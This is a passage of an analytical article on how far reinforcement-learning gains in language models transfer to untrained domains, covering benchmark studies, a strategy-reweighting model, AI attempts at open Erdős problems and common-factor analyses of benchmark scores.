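| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
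| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Cheng and colleagues ran Qwen and Gemma on 14 tests outside mathematics. Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four, and their scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14. Both models got worse on two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

A few of these changes are tiny, and Gemma gained so little in mathematics that there was little improvement to transfer. Gemma also differs from Qwen in its developer, pretraining data and earlier fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Changes of a few points are also not very reliable. Huan and colleagues saw Qwen gain 0.8 points on IFEval and 5.0 on HaluEval. Cheng and colleagues started from the same model and drew on the same collection of problems, but saw it lose 6.6 points on IFEval and 6.7 on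 HaluEval.

However, better formatting can't explain all of Qwen's gains. On HEAD-QA and MC-TACO, the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Qwen's score rose by only 0.9 points on HEAD-QA, which tests healthcare knowledge, but by 13.5 points on MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time.

The losses also have more than one cause. One ToolUse question required Qwen to request five facts about axolotls. Before training, it made the correct request and stopped. After training, it made the same request, then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, which the scoring counted as wrong even though the model could still use the tool. In a HaluEval question, the trained model accepted a false claim about which of two magazines was older, which looks more like a real error of judgement.

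After training on 5,000 programming problems as well as the mathematics, Qwen reached 30.2% on CodeContests and 72.1% on ACPBench, but its ToolUse score fell further, to 20.6%. Training the models to imitate worked solutions did much more damage than reinforcement learning. It made Qwen worse on ten of the 14 untrained tests and Gemma worse on all 14. The solutions came from another Qwen model, which may be why they suited Qwen better.

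### How training could reweight strategies

Cheng and colleagues propose a mathematical model of why identical training can help with one task and hurt another. They divide a response into two stages. The language model picks a strategy z for the problem x, such as searching every case or simplifying an equation, and then uses it to produce an answer y. The probability of a response is therefore

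P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Reinforcement learning rewards strategies that work on the training problems, so they become more probable. The change carries over to a new problem to the extent that the network represents it similarly to the training problems. If S is the set of strategies that training favours for the new problem, and M the set that would solve it, the probability of choosing a strategy that works becomes

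P_after(M) = P_before(strategies in both S and M) / P_before(S)

Suppose the base model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training eliminates C while keeping A and B in the same ratio. Dividing by their combined probability of 0.8 gives A a new probability of 0.625 and B 0.375. If only A solves the new task, success rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If only C solves it, success falls from 0.2 to 0. If B and C solve it but A doesn't, success falls from 0.5 to 0.375, even though training made B more likely.

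The same account explains why imitation is riskier. Reinforcement learning keeps every strategy that works equally well across the relevant training problems, while imitation keeps only those the teacher used. If strategies A and B work equally well in training but the teacher always used B, the success rate on a new task that only A solves would fall from 0.5 to 0.

These results depend on strong assumptions:

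- The model chooses from a fixed list of strategies, and training cannot add to it.
- The network's internal representation of each problem stays fixed, and no training problem's representation is a combination of the others'.
- Training continues until it converges, with only a vanishingly small penalty for moving away from the base model.
- Training does not change how well the model carries out each strategy on the new task. In the example, a suitable strategy also always succeeds.

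The set S also contains only the strategies with the most support from training, so A and B must tie for both to be included. If A worked on slightly more of the relevant problems than B, the formula would put all the probability on A. Real training stops long before it converges, so a strategy with less support would become rarer without disappearing.

Cheng and colleagues tested how mathematics training changes the strategies Qwen uses by collecting 16 responses to each of 240 questions before and after training. A language model described the strategy in each response and grouped matching strategies. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used binary search eight times, compared every pair of numbers six times and used another method twice. After training, it used binary search all 16 times.

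This fits the formula but does not test its predictions about other tasks. Testing them would require measuring in advance which strategies a new task needs and how closely the network relates that task to the training problems. Without those measurements, the account can explain either a gain or a loss after the fact.

### Whether training adds abilities or selects them

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing strategies more often, its gains in an untrained domain depend on what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers have tried to settle whether it does more than this with Pass@N, which allows a model N attempts at each problem. If it doesn't, the base model should catch up with the trained model when given enough attempts.

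According to Cheng and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yue and others found that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts, but fewer when given many. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its Pass@1 is 10%, and its Pass@100 is almost 100%. After training, it solves one problem 60% of the time and never solves the other. Its Pass@1 rises to 30%, but its Pass@100 falls to 50%.

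Another 2025 study, *ProRL*, reported that prolonged training instead increased the range of problems a model could solve. Cheng and colleagues found both patterns with 1,024 attempts per problem. The table gives Qwen's scores before and after mathematics training.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
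| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

The AIME results are weak evidence for either side because each year's test has only 30 questions. The drop in 2024 came from two questions, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. The rise in 2025 also came from two questions, one of which the trained model solved only once.

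BoxNet is more informative. Its 100 planning problems require moving boxes to their targets, sometimes through other squares, and the training contained only mathematics. Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%, so the trained model solved problems that the base model had missed in all 1,024 attempts. After training, Gemma solved 30 of the problems within 1,024 attempts, up from 16, although its Pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

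Even this doesn't prove that training added a strategy. If the base model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, it has only about a 10% chance of finding it within 1,024 attempts. If training makes that solution 100 times as frequent, the model will almost certainly find it. Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting existing solutions can raise or lower Pass@N, depending on how it changes the success rate on problems that the model solves about once in N attempts.

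One BoxNet problem is hard to reconcile with the reweighting formula. Gemma never solved it in 1,024 attempts before training, which suggests a success rate below about 0.3%, and solved it 749 times afterwards. If training only reweighted existing strategies, the ones it kept must have had a combined probability of at most 0.4% in the base model, so training would have discarded nearly everything the model used to try. Gemma may instead have become better at carrying out a plan, which the formula excludes by assumption. In one of the failed attempts before training, it delivered only one of the three boxes.

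There is also clear evidence that training can make a model lose abilities. After Qwen was trained on mathematics and programming, its Pass@1 on CodeContests rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. It solved 12 new problems but no longer solved 22 that it had solved before. The base model had solved one of these 22 in 375 of 1,024 attempts, using a fast method based on sorting, but every program the trained model wrote for it was too slow. This problem is like the task that only strategy C could solve.

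Of the trained model's 3,840 responses, 487 (12.7%) used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 responses to the same question, but 16 responses are too few to establish that training added these strategies. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, the chance that it doesn't appear in 16 responses is 0.95^16, or 44%. For a strategy used 1% of the time, the chance is 85%. A second batch of 16 responses from the base model would also include some that use strategies missing from the first, and measuring their share would show how much of the 12.7% comes from small samples. The questions did not include BoxNet, so the figure doesn't measure how the model improved there.

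More attempts would help only up to a point, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so the base model could in principle produce nearly any solution eventually. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how rare it must have been before training. For a user who gets one answer, a rise from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in two is as good as a new ability. But the difference between a rare ability and an absent one still matters for predicting transfer, because training can make a strategy common only if the model sometimes produces it and earns a reward.

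### Transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks

All this training relied on questions with checkable answers. Many requests, such as those for advice or a letter, have no single correct answer. Developers usually train models on such requests using a reward model, a separate network that has learned from human preferences to score a whole response.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on Qwen3-4B-Base. It kept the algorithm and the number of prompts (5,000) the same and varied the subject of the prompts and the source of the reward. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test conversation by using another language model to compare a model's responses with those of a reference model.

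| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answers checked | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

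Chat training improved mathematics and programming about as much as mathematics training did, except on the hardest competition problems. Mathematics training improved conversation a great deal, but far less than chat training did. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields, did not close the gap, scoring 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0% on Arena-Hard. *Breaking Barriers* reports a similar asymmetry, in which training on less structured questions improved mathematics and programming but the reverse did not hold.

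Surprisingly, training on chat improved the model's mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to score correct, well-reasoned answers higher. The chat prompts also span several subjects. Alternatively, the base model may already have had most of this ability and needed only a little training of any kind to show it. A set of 1,000 prompts was enough for most of the improvement in checkable domains, which fits this explanation better than the idea that the model learned new mathematics.

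Yin and colleagues show that the improvement goes beyond better formatting. On MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of responses to about 20%, while correct answers with bad formatting were rare from the start. But a model can also reason better by more consistently using a method it already had, as Cheng and colleagues describe.

The conversation results are simpler to explain. A check on the final answer doesn't reward tact, clarity or a helpful choice of detail, so it doesn't train a model to improve at them. Chat training was close to the test, because its reward model and the judges in the conversation tests all assess which response people would prefer. The gap still persisted when Arena-Hard's scoring discounted length and formatting, with chat training at 77.0% and mathematics training at 62.8%. Mixing the two kinds of prompts under one reward model kept the gains in mathematics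 and most of those in conversation.

### Training on games

The ARC-AGI-3 results left open whether training on games helps with other tasks. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GlyphBench* with over 360 game tasks that present the playing area as a grid of text symbols. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks for 100 updates, a second copy on 100 mathematics problems, and a third on 100 programming problems. They then gave all the models 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles in algebra, geometry, graphs and other areas.

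Training on games raised accuracy from 56.0% to 63.5%, compared with 62.3% after training on mathematics and 59.0% after training on programming. The gains from games were largest in areas such as graphs, algebra and ARC-style puzzles. Accuracy also rose on the 23 kinds of puzzle in the collection that were not games, from 48.5% to 58.1% with a smaller output limit.

Game training's lead over mathematics training is much less certain than its gain over the base model. The model trained on mathematics scored higher when outputs were limited to 2,000 or 8,000 tokens instead of 32,000. It also solved slightly more problems at least once in three attempts. Each figure comes from a single training run. The game training was also more varied, because every game task can generate new situations, while the mathematics training repeated 100 fixed problems.

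Part of the improvement may come from shorter answers. The model reached the 32,000-token limit on 22.6% of attempts before training and 6.5% after training on games, and its average answer became about a third shorter. A model that stops repeating itself will finish more puzzles without having learned new ways to solve them. Creus Castanyer and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't identify the cause.

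The benefit did not clearly extend to more demanding work. On recent mathematics competitions, accuracy was 78.6% before game training and 78.4% after. On the bug reports of SWE-bench Verified, it fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, and on a harder version it rose from 8.0% to 8.9%. Either change could be due to chance. The clear gains were therefore on short puzzles with exact rules, which are fairly similar to games.

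The choice of training environments may affect how far the gains transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study of agents trained by reinforcement learning, found that performance in other domains correlated strongly with how much information the training environments made the agent process at each step and how much planning they required.

### From small models to leading systems

The controlled experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and most runs had at most a few hundred updates. Leading systems are far larger, and their developers train them for longer on many more kinds of task. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate how far reinforcement learning gains transfer in those systems.

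Single-domain experiments may overstate what further training in one domain would do for a leading system. The largest gains outside the trained domain came in models that had not yet learned to answer questions, a stage commercial models passed long ago. Gemma, which had already been through instruction tuning, gained little from training on mathematics and scored lower on most other tests. But these experiments may understate the effect of training on many domains together. Amodei's claim, like the forecast by Barnett and colleagues, was that generality comes from variety in training, and training on mathematics alone cannot test that. A larger model may also have learned more strategies in pretraining that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

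Longer training does not resolve the uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 updates of two Qwen runs, then extended the runs to 350 updates, which nearly doubled the computation. One curve assumed that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of computation C:

score(C) = R₀ + B × log(C / C₀)

where R₀ is the base model's score and B and C₀ are fitted to the results. The other curve levels off. Both predicted later scores in mathematics fairly well, but they were less reliable for programming and planning. A developer can therefore forecast progress in a trained domain with more confidence than its effects elsewhere.

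Outsiders do not know which domains were left out of a commercial system's reinforcement learning. Higher scores in law or medicine after a new round of training are not evidence of transfer if the round included law and medicine, and simultaneous gains on many benchmarks are ambiguous for the same reason. Developers could remove much of this ambiguity by publishing the domains in each stage of reinforcement learning, the amount of training in each domain, and scores on a fixed set of tests before and after every stage. They could do this without releasing the training problems.

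A developer could go further and leave one domain out. It would train several copies of a large model that already follows instructions, some on one domain, some on ten and some on a hundred, with the same total amount of training. Every copy would then take tests in a domain, chosen in advance, that none of them had trained on. Another copy would train on that domain directly. Transfer could then be expressed as a share of what direct training achieves:

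share transferred = gain without training on the domain / gain from training on it

If direct training raised a model's score on a legal test by 10 points and training in other domains raised it by 2, the transferred gain would be 20% of the gain from direct training. Researchers could repeat the runs to estimate how much of the difference was due to chance. They could also train another copy of the model only to give complete answers in the right form, to measure how much of the gain came from that.

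If diverse training produces general rules, the share of the gain that reaches a held-out domain should grow as training domains are added, even when none of them resembles it. If models transfer by recombining skills, the share should depend on whether training strengthened the skills the held-out domain needs. If models perform well across many domains because their training covered those domains, the share should stay small until training includes something close to the held-out domain.

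## Problems with no published solution

Developers train models heavily in mathematics, so an open mathematical problem belongs to a familiar domain, unlike an invented game, and only its answer is new. If a model is the first to solve such a problem, it can't have copied the solution from a published source, which rules out the simplest version of the coverage view. It may still have learned every method it used from its training data.

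### Degrees of novelty

Some problems that appear to be open already have solutions. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing solutions that he had overlooked. The result was useful as a literature search.

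A model can also apply a known method to a problem that nobody had tried it on. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

Combining methods from distant fields is harder because few texts use them together, and success would be good evidence for the recombination view. Introducing a new concept would be a larger step. Around 1830, Évariste Galois studied the symmetries among an equation's solutions to work out which equations can be solved using roots, and this use of symmetry grew into group theory. A comparable advance by a model would be hard to describe as a combination of skills it already had.

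It is often unclear how novel a solution is. Adamczewski and Bloom, following the mathematician Terence Tao, treat contamination as a spectrum from reproducing a published proof to recombining published results in ways that count as real research. They add that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to an existing method, and that experts may take a long time to recognize this.

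### Sixty-eight open problems

AI companies usually announce the problems their models solve and not the ones they fail to solve. OpenAI described the ten results it published in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026 as a selection. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not disclose how many.

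Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath Erdős to measure how often models solve open mathematical problems. Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the 652 problems listed as open on his website in August 2026. He chose the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting, and only included those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with at most 72 hours of working time and $300 of computation. It has no human help or internet access, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

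A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom report that further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, brought its total to five.

| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | How small can n whole numbers be if every subset has a different sum? | Conjecture disproved | 2 of 4 |
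| #74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if its finite parts are all nearly two-colourable? | Conjecture disproved | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | How few primes can divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers? | Conjecture proved | 4 of 4 |
| #548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | How fast can the number of links grow in networks that avoid a given pattern? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 |

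Astra did far better on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level problems with known answers. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. The two scores differ for reasons besides novelty. Someone had already solved every Tier 4 problem, so known methods were enough, but an open conjecture may be beyond all of them. The Erdős set also requires a complete formal proof, while Tier 4 requires only the right answer.

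### What a 3% success rate means

Astra's chance of success varied between problems, rather than being 3% on each. It solved #74 and #126 on every attempt, so its success on them was not luck, and the other four models failed on both. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the problems it never solved, or about three each. That is too few to rule out a low chance of success, so more attempts would probably solve more problems.

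Bloom's selection also lowers the solve rate, because he looked for difficult problems. By August, people and models had already removed many of the easier ones from his list. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had previously solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. The score is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would solve an ordinary research problem. It also doesn't show that Astra lacks an ability that mathematicians have, since specialists had failed to solve many of these problems for decades.

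Requiring a proof in Lean adds more difficulty to some problems than to others. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Epoch AI, the written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result missing from Lean's library. A model is much more likely to finish within $300 if its proof is short and elementary. Most of Astra's solutions are elementary, but the requirement for a formal proof could explain this as much as the limits of what the model can invent.

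The low rate is also out of date. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release by OpenAI that month. Those solutions did not come from runs under Epoch's rules, so they do not raise any model's score, but they make it hard to argue that nearly all of the problems were too difficult for AI.

### A proof by counting

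The most accessible of Astra's five solutions is its proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture (#548), which dates from 1962. A network is a set of points joined by links, and a tree is a connected network without loops, such as a chain of points or one central point linked to several others. The conjecture is that every network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points.

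Suppose six people form two groups of three, and each person knows only the others in their own group. This network has six links and contains no tree with four points, because each group has only three people. For n = 6 and k = 4, the formula gives six links, so the conjecture implies that any network of six people with seven links contains every four-point tree.

The proof considers all n! ways of putting the points in order. For each ordering, it counts the later points that have a link to the first one. Every point comes first in (n − 1)! orderings, and every link has two ends, so in a network with m links the total is

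2m(n − 1)!

Astra then used induction, which builds a result up from simpler cases, to show that for any tree T with k points

2m(n − 1)! ≤ C(T) + (k − 2)n!

Here C(T) is the number of counted cases in which the first point, the linked point and the points between them contain a copy of T that starts at the first point. If the network contains no copy of T, C(T) is zero, and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A network with more links than this must therefore contain T, which is the conjecture.

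In the example with two groups, the left side is 2 × 6 × 120 = 1,440, and the right side without copies of T is 2 × 720, also 1,440. A seventh link would raise the left side to 1,680, so C(T) could no longer be zero.

Counting the same thing in two ways, considering every ordering and using induction are standard techniques in combinatorics. Mathematicians already had an easy proof by induction that twice as many links are enough. The new part is the choice of what to count, which lets the induction reach the exact limit. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant", but they do not trace its parts to earlier work. On the evidence so far, it looks like a new arrangement of known methods, as the recombination view would predict. But much good human mathematics also rearranges known methods, and the model still had to find an arrangement that specialists had missed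 for 60 years.

The disproof of #1 answers a question about sums by constructing a sequence of matrices, so it comes closest of the five to linking fields, although Bloom found it more natural to restate the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points). For #126, Astra produced three apparently distinct proofs, which show that at least about n^(1/8), n^(1/3) or n^(1/2) primes must divide the sums, depending on the proof. Earlier work guaranteed only about log n. A single overlooked source could explain one of these proofs, but is unlikely to explain all three. Bloom considers the proof of #571 the most difficult, and says experts will need time to work out how it relates to the many special cases already proved.

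### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the model's training began on 28 August. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company told reporters that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

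This time OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* puts the number at about 4,000 and describes the manuscripts as the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. If each of the 372 groups of results answers one problem, the model produced a publishable claim for about 9% of the problems. This figure is hard to compare with Astra's 3% because the problems were different and many of the claims may be wrong.

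About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof soon after the release, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The rest depend on written arguments that specialists have to read. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. These early corrections do not give an error rate, since experts could not have read most of the collection in a day.

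A Lean proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms. SiliconANGLE notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Erdős problem #741, for example, refers to the "density" of a set, which has several precise meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom report that a different AI agent disproved part of the problem under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. Both results can be correct, even though they give different answers to what looks like one question.

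Mathematicians' published reactions have focused more on the release itself than on the methods in the proofs. A commentator in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Tao shared a statement, quoted in TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*, in which the Association for Human Mathematics calls the release "a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Neither reaction addresses whether the proofs are correct or their ideas new. International Business Times reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. When the collection appeared, no one had independently confirmed its most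 famous claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science.

On 26 October, OpenAI claimed that a model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a standard computer science puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three values. The hypothesis says that in the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the proof checked in Lean covers a slightly weaker result than the paper, but one that would still refute the hypothesis. The two researchers who formulated the hypothesis are still reviewing the work with a third expert. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*,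 all three said that their participation does not certify it.

If the refutation holds up, it will be hard to explain by how often the answer appears in the training data, because hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis is true. McCoy and colleagues found that models tend towards answers that are common in writing, and here the common answer would be wrong. The refutation could still rely entirely on known methods.

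### Unpublished ideas and open-ended research

Even when a problem has no published solution, someone may have made progress on it and shared that progress with a model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. Information Age reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

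A similar dispute arose in biology. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If those findings influenced the result, the discovery is weak evidence that Claude can reach new biology by itself. Settling the question would require comparing what the group shared with what the model received, including any of the group's conversations used in training, and what it produced, because the date of first publication doesn't show whether the findings influenced the result.

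Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from unpublished AI papers so that there were no published answers to draw on. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they fit the reinforcement learning experiments, where skill at tasks with an exact check transferred only partly to tasks that need judgement. Deciding whether an experiment answers a research question convincingly takes judgement, because no program can check this the way an agent can test whether its code runs.

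### Judging the methods

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has come closest to testing novelty under controlled conditions. It uses problems that its contributors had solved in their own research without yet publishing the solutions. In the first round, in February 2026, outside teams submitted attempts. Scientific American reported that some seemed to come from week-long dialogues with mathematicians, which made the model's contribution hard to separate. One expert thought that the correct AI solutions had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", although much stronger models have appeared since.

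The organizers ran four AI systems themselves for the second round. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The referees considered novelty as well as correctness, but a passing grade does not show which methods were new.

A more informative test would combine this reviewing process with a fixed set of open problems. An independent group would choose the problems after a model's training ended, not share its own ideas with the developer, and publish every success and failure. Experts would then receive the model's correct proofs, rewritten in a uniform style and mixed with recent human proofs of comparable results. For each proof, they would identify the closest earlier work and judge whether the proof adapts a known method, joins methods from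 separate fields or introduces a new concept. If the model's training data were public, researchers could also search it for the proofs' key steps and see how often the experts had mistaken an obscure idea for a new one.

Even this would test only how well models answer questions that people have chosen. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) is often much harder in his own work than proving them. A test of that ability would ask models to propose lemmas, definitions and conjectures, and it might take years to see whether mathematicians used them.

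## Whether advances arrive in many domains at once

Success on open problems in mathematics doesn't show whether other kinds of work are advancing too. Benchmarks cover more domains, and their scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that Google released Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen varied benchmarks on which the model had the best results, and that such tables are now common. Either a single ability that carries over to every domain or separate training for each domain would produce this pattern.

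### A common factor in benchmark scores

Similarly, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single factor, general intelligence, was responsible. Researchers now look for such a factor in language models. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. They find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. If it accounts for most of the variance in the table, one number per model is enough to predict most of the scores.

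When K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with each other, and r isn't negative, the first component's share of the variance is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance in scores. It would explain 20% even if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, so a high share means less when it comes from only a few benchmarks.

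Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. They suggested that the factor may be stronger in models partly because the tests were long and reliable, and partly because they were less varied than a full intelligence test, with no spatial problems. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training.

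Other samples give similar results. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance among 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks, and the first three together explained about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

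Ruan and colleagues also found that within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in training. This is evidence of a common cause, but not necessarily of transfer. Pretraining text covers many domains, so more training on it could improve a model's performance in all of them even if what the model learned about law didn't help it with chemistry.

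Epoch AI turned the common factor into a continuously updated measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is roughly

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 73%. The shared scale makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that results from other models link the benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the index gained seven more benchmarks in July 2026.

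An index with one number per model assumes a common factor, so its existence can't prove that there is one. How well the number fits the scores is better evidence, and Epoch AI reports a very good fit. In its principal component analysis of the underlying data, the first component explained about half the variance, a lower share than in the other studies but on a more varied set of benchmarks. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

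### How separate training can look like transfer

Suppose a developer has ten teams, each responsible for one domain, and no team's work affects any other domain. The developer releases one model a year for five years. Each team raises its score by an average of 10 points a year, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 5 points. The yearly improvement then contributes a variance of 200 to each domain's scores (the numbers 0 to 4 have a variance of 2, which is multiplied by 10²), and the random variation adds 25. The correlation between any two domains is about

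200 / (200 + 25) = 0.89

By the earlier formula, one component explains 90% of the variance in the ten domains, although there was no transfer at all.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found the same share in real data. Among 19 models with scores on five well-known benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. He then subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark to see whether models that scored high for their release date on one benchmark also did so on the others. The share fell to 77%. In the example with ten teams, the same correction would leave only random variation, so release dates alone don't explain the real pattern.

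Subtracting the trend doesn't rule out separate training, however. Companies that release models in the same month can have very different budgets, and a richer company can train its model more in every domain. That model would then do better than expected for its release date on every test, even without transfer.

Krakauer argues that the common factor is weakening as models specialize. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. He also found that after removing the common factor from the five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. This is weaker evidence of specialization than it seems, because the common factor is nearly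 an equally weighted average of the five scores. Removing it leaves remainders that add up to about zero, which by itself produces an average correlation of about −1/4.

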